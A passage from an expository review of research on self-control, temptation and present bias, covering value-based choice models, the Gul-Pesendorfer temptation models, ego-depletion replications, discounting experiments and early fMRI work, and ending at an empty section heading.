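Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, argue that self-control is nothing special. People use the word when someone sticks to a goal although another option conflicts with it, but the choosing works as it does anywhere else. A dieter deciding between a burger and a salad rates each on attributes such as taste, health and how well the choice fits her picture of herself. The worth of an option is a weighted sum,

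SV = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …,

where SV stands for subjective value, each a is the score on one attribute, and each w is the weight that attribute has for her at the time. Suppose she scores the dishes like this:

| | Taste | Health | Self-image | Worth with taste in mind | Worth with health in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Salad | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

When she is thinking mostly about taste, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and she prefers the burger. Then something reminds her of her last check-up, the weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she prefers the salad. The burger is as tasty as before, and she hasn't suppressed any desire for it.

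She could also have come to choose the salad by noticing the tomatoes on top, thinking of her progress, or picking a restaurant with no burgers. Berkman and colleagues object that theories with a hot and a cold system reduce all of these to one process, the inhibition of an impulse.

Their model also offers an explanation of how timing affects choice. The brain's estimate of an option's worth fluctuates, so the brain adds up successive estimates until the total for one option passes a threshold. Suppose the burger's appeal registers at once, while the salad's advantages take longer because they are more abstract. She orders the burger if the waiter is standing over her, but the salad if he gives her a minute. A single process produces both choices, so the model doesn't need an impulsive system to explain the quick one and a reflective system to explain the slow one. Because the estimates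 fluctuate, she may also order differently on two identical days without having tried harder on either.

The feeling of being pulled in two directions has a similar explanation. Each dish gains value while she is considering it, and these shifts are more unpleasant because the choice feels partly moral. Someone with two good job offers also feels torn, but we don't usually infer from this that he has a separate self for each job.

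That is a strong reply to anyone who infers from how temptation feels that the self has parts, but it is weaker as evidence for the model itself. Berkman and colleagues concede that no one has a complete list of the attributes that matter, which makes choices hard to predict in advance. If the dieter orders the burger when the weighted total favours salad, a theorist can always add comfort to the list. To test the model properly, an experimenter would have to fix the attributes beforehand, estimate their weights from some of the dieter's choices and predict the others.

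The model also leaves open what a judgement is. When the man in bed judges that it would be best to get up, he may be reporting the result of the weighted sum. He will then get up unless the sum changes first, and there is no akrasia, as Socrates thought. Or his judgement may be only one input to the sum, because he values acting consistently with his view of himself. He can then judge one option best and choose another, but judging an option best is no longer the same as valuing it most. The second reading better fits Bratman's drinker Sam, who never stops thinking that he should put the glass down. It also allows, as Alfred Mele holds, that the motive a person acts on can differ from his judgement.

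### What effort costs

If self-control is an ordinary choice, a person should weigh the effort it takes like any other disadvantage. Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and two colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of mental effort reflects an opportunity cost. A person can attend to only a few things at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up others. The better the alternative, the more effortful the task feels. A student should therefore find the same page of sums harder with her phone on the desk than with it in another room. The idea also explains why someone worn out by paperwork can feel energetic again as soon as a friend suggests going out.

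*Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2013) combined earlier brain-imaging studies and found an anatomical link between self-control and the registering of mental effort. Kool and colleagues inferred that people who go out of their way to avoid demanding tasks should have poor self-control, and according to Berkman and colleagues, they do. But Kool and colleagues presented the cost of self-control as one half of an economic theory whose other half divides the decision-maker into two selves. Evidence for the cost doesn't show how many selves a person has.

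Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen treat control as an investment. In their theory, also published in 2013, the brain compares possible amounts of control and picks the one with the highest expected value:

expected value of control = Σ P(outcome | amount of control) × value(outcome) − cost(amount of control).

Suppose refusing cake is worth 10 to the dieter and eating it is worth nothing. With no effort she refuses 20% of the time, for an expected value of 2. A little effort raises the chance to 60% but subtracts 1, for a total of 5. A great deal of effort raises it to 80% but subtracts 4, for a total of 4. She does best with a little effort, even though she will then eat the cake 40% of the time. If refusing were worth 20, the totals would be 4, 11 and 12, and a great deal of effort would be best.

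This makes some lapses look reasonable. When she eats the cake, she acts against her view that refusing would be better, but she has made the right amount of effort given how burdensome effort is to her. A critic could say that the same problem arises again for effort. If she judged that today was worth a great effort and still made a small one, a defender of the theory would have to say that some estimate other than her judgement set the effort.

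### The trouble with ego depletion

For years, the main rival to these accounts of effort was the idea that willpower depends on a limited resource that each act of self-control uses up. Psychologists call the resulting weakness ego depletion. In the best-known experiment, published in 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Students who had to eat radishes instead later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those allowed to eat the chocolate.

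Large replications have found the effect to be close to zero. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and a group of 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a difference of 0.06 among more than 3,500 people at 36 laboratories. The proposal that the missing supply was glucose is also weak, because a short bout of self-control uses very little of the sugar available to the brain.

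Even before these failures, some results fit poorly with the idea of a fuel. People who had supposedly run out did as well as anyone else on the next task if the reward was good enough, though a reward would not replace used-up fuel. On the investment account, a reward raises the value of trying, so people try.

Defenders of value-based choice had explained depletion as a change in priorities, with people caring less about duty and more about something enjoyable after a dull task. If there is little or no depletion in these experiments, that account has little to explain. It is compatible with a small effect, because a few minutes of tedious work might hardly change anyone's priorities, but it would have been compatible with a large effect too. The failed replications are therefore evidence against the idea that willpower uses up a fuel, but they are not evidence that people have a single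 scale of value. They also do not count against theories with several selves, since few of those theories need a fuel.

### Paying to remove the cake

Keeping cake out of the house looks like one self tying another's hands. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed that it need not be. Their agent chooses a menu in the morning, for example by picking a restaurant, and chooses a dish from it at lunch. A menu A is worth

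U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum runs over the dishes on the menu. The function u gives the worth of a dish to someone who can have nothing else, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she orders the dish with the highest u + v. If that dish is x, the menu is worth u(x) minus the gap between the most tempting dish's v and v(x). Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this gap as the cost of self-control.

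Let salad have a u of 5 and a v of 0, and let cake have 2 for both.

| Menu | She orders | Highest u + v | Highest v | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cake only | Cake | 4 | 2 | 2 |

She eats salad whether or not there is cake, but having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value to her by 2, so she would give up as much as 2 to go somewhere that doesn't serve it. If cake were more tempting, with a v of 4, its u + v would be 6. She would then order it, and the full menu would be worth 2, the same as a menu of cake alone.

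Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has the same preferences in the morning and at lunch, so she is simply better off without the cake. If her morning and lunchtime selves had different preferences, removing the cake would please one and might disappoint the other, and an economist would have no obvious way to choose between them. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that a model like theirs, in which preferences stay the same, also covers the preference reversals that led other economists to assume preferences that change over time.

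They derived the formula from four conditions on how people rank menus. Three are close to standard assumptions about rational choice. The new one, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. This makes sense if only the most tempting dish matters. It fails for someone who can't tell in the morning whether she will crave something sweet or salty. For her, a menu of salad, cake and crisps may be worse than salad with only cake or only crisps, because it will tempt her whichever craving comes. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) ask more generally what someone who faces temptation but is otherwise a standard rational agent would do.

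### Two selves with the same choices

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) describe a long-run self who can restrain a series of short-run selves at some loss to herself. Their model can produce exactly the same figures. Suppose cake gives 4 units of pleasure at lunch but takes away 2 later, while salad gives none at lunch and 5 later. Suppose also that restraint takes away half a unit for each unit of immediate pleasure forgone. With both on the menu, salad is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the long-run self and cake is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she orders salad. Without cake on the menu, salad is worth 5. Whenever the loss from restraint is linear in the pleasure forgone, as it is here, the model satisfies all of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions. Fudenberg and Levine also say that the two selves could be two subsystems of one self.

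They prefer a cost that rises more and more steeply, partly because people give in more easily when they are holding a long number in mind. This does change behaviour. Take a simplified version of one of their examples, in which the cost is the *square* of the pleasure forgone:

| | Worth before the cost of restraint | Immediate pleasure | Net worth without cake on the menu | Net worth with cake on the menu |
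|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Frozen yoghurt | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Cake | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |

Offered salad or frozen yoghurt, the agent orders salad. When cake is added to the menu, she switches to yoghurt, although she doesn't want the cake enough to order it. Holding out for salad now takes too much self-control, so she compromises. If the effort of self-control rose in a straight line with the temptation resisted, she would still order salad, because adding cake would increase the effort needed to choose salad or yoghurt by the same amount.

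A steeper cost also yields the testable prediction that people will be more virtuous when they might not get what they order. When this agent is offered only salad or cake, cake is worth 2 and salad is worth 1, so she orders cake. If there is only a 50% chance that the kitchen can serve either dish, the expected benefit of choosing salad halves, but the cost of restraint falls to a quarter. Salad is now worth 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 and cake is worth 1, so she orders salad.

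Such a test would show whether restraint gets harder the more of it a person needs, but not how many selves she has, since this can also happen to someone with a single self. Her choices between salad and yoghurt fit a single ranking if it includes the effort of ordering each dish, though they fit no single ranking of the dishes alone. The ranking must also include effort for Gul and Pesendorfer's agent, because salad is worth 5 to her on one menu and 3 on another.

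Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, derive the same ranking of menus from a contest between a planner, who cares about u + v, and a doer, who cares only about v. Each spends a resource, such as energy, to get the dish it prefers, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. With the original numbers, the doer gains 2 from getting cake instead of salad, and the planner gains 1 from the reverse. In equilibrium the doer spends 4/9 of a unit and the planner 2/9, so the person eats cake two thirds of the time. Judged by u, the full menu is worth ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3, the same as before.

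Her choice of restaurant would not distinguish her from Gul and Pesendorfer's agent, because both value the three menus at 5, 3 and 2 and would pay up to 2 to avoid cake. They would differ at lunch, where their agent always eats salad and she usually eats cake. But even a person who ate cake on two days out of three need not contain a planner and a doer. Her valuation might be noisy, as in the model of Berkman and colleagues, or the temptation might vary from day to day.

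Bénabou and Pycia also point out that Gul and Pesendorfer still need two sets of preferences to describe the choice at lunch, one for what the agent chooses and one for what tempts her. They are right that this makes two scales of value, but it doesn't make two agents. Temptation can make it harder for her to order salad without there being a second agent who plans to get the cake.

### Byrnes's two thoughts

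These models don't explain why people side with one of their motives and regard the other as an intruder. Steven Byrnes offers an explanation in his essay *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (last revised July 2026). His example, like this report's first, involves a train and a warm bed.

Byrnes starts from thoughts rather than desires. Every thought has a valence, which makes it more or less motivating. The brain keeps thoughts with positive valence and discards those with negative valence, and a positive thought tends to prompt ideas for making it come true. A thought's valence comes partly from innate drives, such as hunger or the wish to be liked, and partly from what the person has learned.

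The man in bed has two thoughts with positive valence. One is of *himself* getting up and catching the train. The other is of the pillow's softness and doesn't include him. People ordinarily picture an inner self that does their wanting, so he takes the thought about himself as evidence of what he wants. The softness seems to belong to the pillow, and its pull feels like an outside force stopping him from doing what he wants. According to Byrnes, both pulls come from the same motivational machinery, and the inner self is only how the man perceives part of it.

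Each thought can lead to planning. He might promise himself a mocha if he gets up and reaches the station early, or he might look for reasons why five more minutes in bed won't matter. He can go back and forth between these projects without having two planners, much as one person can play both sides of a chess game.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that getting up has an advantage. To make the most powerful plans, a person has to consider how he will think and feel later, so he keeps thinking about himself. Byrnes gives the example of a smoker who is trying to quit but finds the idea of a cigarette attractive. The smoker considers driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke will help him overcome his resolution. But this plan makes him think of *himself* smoking, which he dislikes, so he tends to drop it. He can still get a cigarette through a quick plan, even one with several steps,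 that doesn't make him think of himself. Similarly, the man in bed usually drops a plan to stay there once he thinks of himself carrying it out, but he keeps a plan to catch the train.

On this account, willpower is the simplest of the plans that require attention to oneself. The man in bed holds the thought of himself getting up so firmly in mind that he cannot think about the pillow. Because the thought of getting up is attractive, it leads to action. Willpower often fails, and Byrnes suggests this is because people have an innate drive against effortful control of their attention. The harder the man concentrates, the more unpleasant the plan becomes, until he abandons it. If he concentrates too little, he starts thinking about the pillow again.

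Byrnes presents this drive as a hypothesis. Stray thoughts are sometimes useful, so an aversion to shutting them out could have evolved, and its strength could vary with mood. He rejects the idea that the drive exists to save energy, because concentrating barely changes the roughly 20 watts the brain uses, whereas running takes hundreds of watts. He thinks the brainstem could receive a signal of how hard someone is controlling his attention, but he knows of no experiment that has looked for one. Until someone finds such a signal, a drive whose strength varies with mood can explain almost any success or failure of willpower after the fact.

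The account handles some earlier puzzles well. On this account, Sally has no fixed strongest desire, because how strongly the pie attracts her depends on what she is thinking about. Bruce, the frightened burglar, can use willpower to do something he thinks is wrong, perhaps because he likes the picture of himself as someone who didn't run away. People would then have willpower for whatever they like to see themselves doing, which usually but not always agrees with their judgement.

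The heroin user's case is harder to explain, because he can't get the drug with a quick plan in which he never thinks of himself. Byrnes says that people who plan skilfully almost always find the thought of themselves pursuing the goal attractive, at least at that moment. If so, the man has come to want heroin in the full sense by the time he invents the story for his sister, much as Neil Levy would expect. But if the only evidence for this is that he planned well, the claim can't be falsified. It would help to ask people who are trying to quit how they feel when they imagine themselves using the drug, and see whether their answers predict how elaborate their later plans are.

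### What sets the weights?

Shenhav, who helped to develop the investment theory, objects to treating self-control as just another choice. His reasons are clearest in *Filling the gaps* (Frömer and Shenhav, 2022), which contrasts two kinds of experiment. When people choose between snacks, they have to work out which is best. In the Stroop task, they have to name the colour of the letters in a word, such as "blue" written in red. The right answer is obvious, but the task is difficult because people have a strong habit of reading the word instead. The man in bed is more like someone doing the Stroop task, since he already knows what would be best.

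Frömer and Shenhav add that a model of choice describes what happens once the weights and the threshold are set, but something has to adjust them. When the dieter turns her attention to health, she changes *how* she compares the dishes. Berkman and colleagues accept that control can work this way, but say that when and how it does so is still unknown. The theory of control as an investment offers an answer, because the brain could also choose the weights by their expected value. This could lead to a regress, since choosing the weights requires a comparison that may need its own weights. The regress can stop if the brain at some point relies on an estimate learned from experience, without having to choose how to make it.

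Frömer and Shenhav also describe their experiment in which people saw four items at a time and picked either the one they liked most or the one they liked least. When picking the best, people answered faster if the whole set was attractive. When picking the worst, they answered faster if the whole set was unattractive, and brain activity that researchers had linked to value mostly reversed as well. People therefore seem to choose according to how well an option serves their current goal, not how much they like it. They still need a scale of liking, because they couldn't pick the worst item without ranking the items somehow. But researchers can think they are measuring how much someone values an option when they are measuring how well it serves the person's goal.

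Researchers can also infer control where there is none. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav re-examined a claim that people adjust their thresholds during difficult choices, and traced the evidence to a poorly specified model (*Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*). Models with adjustable weights and thresholds fit data easily, so a good fit is weak evidence for either side.

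### A scale that moves

At any one moment, the dieter has a single scale for comparing taste with health, but the rate of exchange keeps changing. When she has taste in mind, she treats one point of taste as worth 3.5 points of health, and a few minutes later as worth about 1.7. She would pay to swap her salad for a burger and then pay again to swap it back, which a unified maximizer would not do.

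A person whose food choices vary could still be a unified maximizer if each dish has a fixed worth to her and her estimates of it contain random error. More time should then make her choices more consistent and reduce the influence of what she happens to look at first. Experimenters can shift people's food choices in a predictable direction by telling them to attend to healthiness, so not all of the variation is random. But the instruction may remind people of a benefit they had always cared about and were neglecting. An experiment could test this by directing the same people to health on one day and to taste on another, giving them plenty of time on both, and asking afterwards which choices they stand by. If their values are fixed, their answers should be the same on both days.

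The single ranking still holds if a salad eaten while thinking of health counts as a different outcome from one eaten while thinking of taste, but then any behaviour would be consistent with it. Byrnes's account raises a more serious problem, because in it valence attaches to thoughts rather than outcomes. Ten more minutes in bed have no fixed value for the man. They are attractive when he thinks of the pillow and unattractive when he imagines lying there as the train leaves.

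If that is right, he has one scale of value and one planner, and no part of him pursues an objective against the rest, so he is not a coalition. But he is not a unified maximizer either, because his choices need not form a consistent ranking of the ways his morning could go.

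## Do preferences reverse as a reward comes near?

If a person is a series of selves, as in Ainslie's theory, her ranking of two rewards must change as the smaller one gets close, even when she has learned nothing new about either. A discount curve that looks hyperbolic is not enough to support the theory. Single-self theories can allow such reversals but don't depend on them. For example, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent pays to avoid cake although her preferences are the same in the morning and at lunch.

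### The average size of present bias

In the beta-delta formula, a smaller β means a stronger present bias, and a β of 1 means none. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* and found an average β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). People showed more present bias about real work than about money, but less than about things they consume.

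Suppose a woman with a β of 0.938 can have £100 today or £105 in a week, and that ordinary discounting over a week is too small to matter. The £105 is worth £98.50 to her, so she takes the £100. If both payments are a month further off, β reduces them equally and she prefers the £105. Her preference will reverse in this way for any later sum between £100 and about £106.60. Above that, she waits even when she could have the £100 today. With a β of 0.75, the upper limit would be about £133.

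These effects are modest. Someone choosing between 50 now and 100 in 1.2 days would need a β of about 0.5 or less to take the 50, so a person with either average β would wait. Effects of this size may explain why people put off a chore even when the terms will be slightly worse later, but they don't explain why someone gives up a job for a drink.

The individual estimates also vary widely around these averages. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the analysis, covered 62 papers. In it, 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed none and 7% showed the opposite. The average for money, after correction for selective reporting, was then 0.87, so the newer studies and methods have moved it closer to 1.

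Money may be a poor test, because people rarely spend it as soon as they get it. Someone who receives £100 today might spend it next month, and if she can borrow cheaply, she has no reason to give up £5 to be paid a week sooner. An earlier review by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021), also found that estimates of present bias for money depend on how long people wait for the supposedly immediate payment.

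### Mistakes that look like impatience

A hyperbolic curve can also come from mistakes in arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) asked 500 people on the recruitment site Prolific to value delayed payments. A participant might see a list of choices between $50 in 12 months and various smaller sums today, and the point at which she switched showed what the delayed $50 was worth to her. The same people also valued "mirrors" of these payments, which involved no delay. In the mirror of this payment, the $50 shrinks 12 times, each time to 96% of its previous size, and the experimenters pay what is left immediately. The mirror is therefore worth exactly $30.64, and anyone who values it differently can lose money.

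In the mirrors, people undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, because they responded too little to the number of steps. With real delays, the same insensitivity would lead people to discount payments heavily for the first month of delay and only lightly for later years, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

Enke and colleagues converted the answers into annual discount rates. For delayed payments, the rate fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year of delay. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. Fitting the beta-delta formula to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, so participants looked more present-biased than the average participant in studies of money, even though the mirrors involved no waiting.

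This shows that errors can produce the pattern, but not that they do so when people face real delays. To test this, Enke and colleagues compared each person's answers to the two kinds of question and found a correlation of 0.34, after allowing for differences between questions. Most of the variation between people remains unexplained. Some of the correlation may come from habits in filling in lists, such as switching near the middle, but those habits would also be errors rather than a taste for early money.

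Enke and colleagues then gave another 645 people questions about delayed payments and asked how sure they were of each answer. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers, and when the same list came up twice, they answered differently 60% of the time. Between delays of about one month and seven years, the annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful answers but only by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. The decline was a tenth as strong among answers that were both confident and consistent as among the rest, so the researchers attribute at least 90% of the decline to error.

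The link also appeared when the researchers compared each person's more confident answers with their less confident ones, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because confident people are more patient or better at arithmetic. It appeared again when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, whereas the delayed payments of money had been hypothetical. The researchers then made the questions harder for 302 people, for instance by writing $40 as $(4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12 and allowing 25 seconds. Discounting became more hyperbolic, as it should if confusion is the cause.

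These results explain away much of the evidence from the shape of the discount curve. They also explain why people seem more impatient when they value two half-year delays separately than when they value the whole year at once. They do not explain why people became more patient when both payments moved further into the future and the gap between them stayed the same. This increase was about 4 percentage points a year for both hypothetical money and real vouchers. In the mirrors, the equivalent change made people look less patient, so errors would tend to hide this effect. The effect was also no stronger among people who were unsure of their answers.

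Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein moved both rewards in this way in an experiment that Ainslie cites, so the criticism applies less to their result than to a fitted hyperbola. But Enke and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the curves imply.

### Asking the same people again

Even a clean result of this kind is only indirect evidence of a reversal. On 1 March, a student may prefer $100 today to $105 next week, and also prefer $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. He holds both preferences on the same day, so he has not changed his mind. Researchers would have to ask him again in four weeks to find out whether he does.

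In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes three properties that economists often conflate. A person's preferences are stationary if, on a given day, adding the same delay to two payments never changes which one he prefers. They are time-invariant if he would make the same choice between a payment today and one next week on whatever day he was asked. They are time-consistent if his ranking of two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. To predict a reversal from answers given on a single day, an experimenter must therefore assume that the person's circumstances and tastes will stay the same.

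Halevy tested this on first-year economics students, who came to the same class every week and so had no extra trouble collecting their money. They chose between $100 immediately and slightly different sums in a week, then between $100 in four weeks and slightly different sums in five. Four weeks later they chose again. A second experiment used a gap of five weeks, and students were not told beforehand that they would repeat the choice.

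| What the students did with the $100 choices | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer every time | 41 | 22 |
| Answered differently about near and distant payments, but kept to their plan | 15 | 3 |
| Answered the same about near and distant payments, but later changed their plan | 25 | 12 |
| Answered differently about near and distant payments, and later changed their plan to match their original answer about near ones | 12 | 6 |
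| Gave three different answers | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

A stable hyperbolic curve predicts the fourth row, with choices shifting towards the immediate payment. Only 3 students in the first experiment and 5 in the second fit that pattern exactly. Nearly half of all the students kept to their plans, or more than half if a change of one step on the list doesn't count.

Still, more students moved towards the immediate payment than away from it, by 59 to 36 in the two experiments together. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in forty. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. Of the 37 who became less patient in the first experiment, 18 had taken every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists. A student with an unpaid bill would do that, but so would one with a very strong present bias. Other students may not have trusted the experimenter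 to come back, which would explain why someone takes the money today but keeps to a patient plan once the later payments have proved reliable.

### Putting off work

Studying choices about work avoids some of the problems with money, because effort, unlike money, can't be saved for later. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) ran a seven-week experiment in which Berkeley students transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris. In the first week, the students divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when the first share of the work was due that day, they divided the tasks again. One of their choices, picked at random, determined what they had to do, and they received $100 at the end if they did everything.

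The 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the second week when planning, but 24.12 when it arrived, a difference of about two minutes of work. This gives a β of 0.888, compared with 0.974 for choices about money. A person's present bias about work was almost uncorrelated with their present bias about money (r = −0.05), which counts against any theory that gives each person a single discount curve.

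A student may also cut his tasks because he is busier than he expected, and there is a hint of this in the results. The gap was 2.47 tasks in the first half of the experiment but 1.59 over both halves, so it must have been only about 0.7 in the second half. Perhaps the students had learned what to expect. Halevy adds that they planned in the laboratory but made the later choices online, so the setting changed as well as the date.

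Random selection might also hide present bias. If a choice is unlikely to be carried out, giving in to temptation brings little immediate relief. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) tested this with 180 online workers who had to count zeros in rows of digits. On a Monday they divided 360 rows between that Wednesday and the next, and on the first Wednesday they chose again. For some workers the second choice was certain to be carried out, while for others the chance was only 10%, 20% or 50%.

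| Chance that Wednesday's choice counts | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

A β of 0.281 would be low enough to produce most of the reversals Ainslie describes. Reddinger quotes an average β of 0.82 for work from the meta-analysis by Cheung and colleagues, so if the lower figure is right, the usual experiments greatly understate present bias about work. But the estimate is imprecise, since each worker in the last two groups made only two choices that mattered. Their β was also nearly the same at 50% as at 100%, so full certainty doesn't seem to explain the difference. These two groups knew which exchange rate between the two weeks would apply, whereas the others had to consider five possible rates. The simpler decision might also have changed their behaviour.

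Reddinger says that postponing work at this rate meant doing 25% more of it, but by the experiment's formula, someone who postponed all 360 rows had only 288 left to do. A worker could therefore sensibly have postponed everything from the start. The evidence for present bias is that more workers wanted to postpone everything on Wednesday than had wanted to on Monday.

Students at leading universities may be unusually good at sticking to plans. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 low-income high-school students in China. When the students chose on the day rather than in advance, they took 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the earlier date. The effect was larger for money than for food, the opposite of the pattern in the meta-analysis. Poorer students may spend money as soon as they get it, which would make it work more like food,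 or they may run short of it in ways they can't predict.

### Who wants to be tied down?

Halevy cites several field studies of whether people want to restrict their own future choices, as Ainslie would expect of anyone who foresees a reversal. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin found that people who showed present bias in hypothetical questions were more likely to open savings accounts that restricted their later choices. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan found that 35% of workers accepted a pay scheme that committed them in advance. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account meant to commit them to quitting, and 11% accepted.

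Take-up rates are not strong evidence for or against reversals. The 89% of smokers who declined may have failed to foresee their own weakness, or wanted to keep access to their money in an emergency. And Gul and Pesendorfer's agent, whose preferences don't reverse, would accept such an offer.

Some of the demand may also be noise. Enke and colleagues mention studies in which confusion produced an apparent wish for commitment. If a bank offers such an account to people who answer partly at random, some will accept by chance, and a refusal only counts as no demand, so it can't cancel out a chance acceptance. Offering the same people a contract with the opposite aim, such as saving less, would help detect this. Anyone who accepts both probably hasn't understood the offer or is trying to please whoever is asking.

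The experiment at Berkeley handles this problem fairly well. In the fourth week, the students could make it more likely that their early plans would count and their later revisions would not. When this was free, 59% wanted it, and Augenblick and colleagues found that these were mainly the students who had already shown present bias about work. Random answers would not have matched earlier behaviour. But the students wouldn't pay for the restriction. Most of them can't have minded breaking the plan much, which is understandable if it only moved two minutes of work to the following week.

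### What a delay task measures

Psychologists often take a preference for smaller-sooner rewards as a measure of impulsiveness or poor self-control. In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, van Baal, Walasek and colleagues argue that the standard task measures neither. In one example, Charlie agrees to buy a colleague's house for $1 million and move in that December. She later decides, after careful thought, to pay $25,000 more to move in two months earlier. She has discounted the future steeply and reversed her preference, but she has not acted on impulse.

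People may also need self-control to choose the smaller-sooner reward. The woman who was too anxious about money to take a holiday needed self-control to take one. A child who could have an apple now or two marshmallows later may think she ought to eat the apple.

Preference reversals depend on how much the discount curve bends, but the hyperbolic formula uses one number, k, for both the bend and the steepness. Finding a higher k among smokers therefore doesn't show that they reverse their preferences more often than other people.

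The tasks can still be useful for prediction. Among the Chinese students, choices about money predicted smoking, drinking, body mass and school results better than choices about food did. If the money task measured a general weakness for temptation, we would expect the food task to predict body mass at least as well. Family income or skill with numbers could affect both the answers and the behaviour. Van Baal and colleagues also cite a review of 27 studies that found no strong relationship between delay tasks and how impulsive people say they are.

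### A reversal with no other explanation

Suppose a worker has to divide 300 rows of counting between this Wednesday and the next, every other week for several months. Chance determines whether she makes the final decision on Monday or on the first Wednesday. Each decision is certain to count, because present bias might disappear if she thought a choice probably wouldn't matter. The terms are simple, and she practises until she gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question on the same day. If she still assigns 200 rows to the first Wednesday when she decides on Monday, but only 100 when she decides on that Wednesday, error is a poor explanation for the difference.

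New information could still explain the change if Wednesdays turn out to be busier than she expects. To rule this out, the experimenter would ask her each Monday how many rows she would choose on Wednesday. If she correctly predicts 100 but still chooses 200 when she decides on Monday, she is not being surprised. She should also be willing to pay to make Monday's decision final, and refuse a contract at the same price that leaves the decision until Wednesday. After Wednesday, she should prefer 200 again for the next round, which a lasting change of taste or a lesson about the work would not explain.

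A pattern like that would be a genuine reversal, though she would be akratic only if she still thought on Wednesday that she should do 200. The experimenter could also help separate Ainslie's view from Loewenstein's by showing her the tedious counting screen on some Mondays and hiding it until after she had chosen on some Wednesdays. If her choices depended on the day, the cause would be delay, but if they depended on whether she had seen the screen before choosing, the cause would be the feeling the work gave her.

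## Does the brain value options once or several times?

A worker who puts off half her counting until next week may have one way of valuing the work that changes as the day arrives, or two that conflict. Her choices look the same in both cases, so neuroscientists have tried to tell them apart with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen across the brain. More oxygen arrives where neurons are active, so researchers look for areas where the signal rises and falls with some feature of a choice, such as how much money is on offer or how soon it will be paid.

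### Money today

The dispute began in 2004, when Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people who were choosing between a smaller sum and a larger one due at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the smaller one was due that day, in two weeks or in a month. The experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out. They expected the two parts of the beta-delta formula to correspond to two systems in the brain, one that responds mainly to immediate rewards (β) and one that weighs all rewards more evenly (δ).

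The results seemed to fit. A group of areas with many dopamine connections, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, was more active when one of the sums was available that day. Parts of the parietal cortex and of the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the head, were equally active whatever the delay. This second group was more active than the first when people turned down money that day for a larger sum later, and the two groups were about equally active when people took the earlier money.

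But money today is also worth more to the person choosing, so a brain area that only tracks value will be more active when immediate money is on offer. McClure and his colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by estimating the value of the options and removing its effect, but they assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week. For someone with a β of 0.7, this removes too little. On their assumption, $20 in two weeks is worth about $17 today, but to this person it is worth only about $12. The method therefore accounts for only $3 of the $8 difference in value between $20 today and $20 in two weeks, and the other $5 would look like a special response to immediacy.

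The evidence for the second system has a different weakness. The areas active in every choice included the visual and motor cortex, which are needed to see the screen and press the button. The researchers excluded these by keeping only areas that were more active when the choice was difficult. Areas that favour patience might meet that criterion, but areas that do arithmetic would too, so the result doesn't show that the second system favours patience.

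### The same areas at every delay

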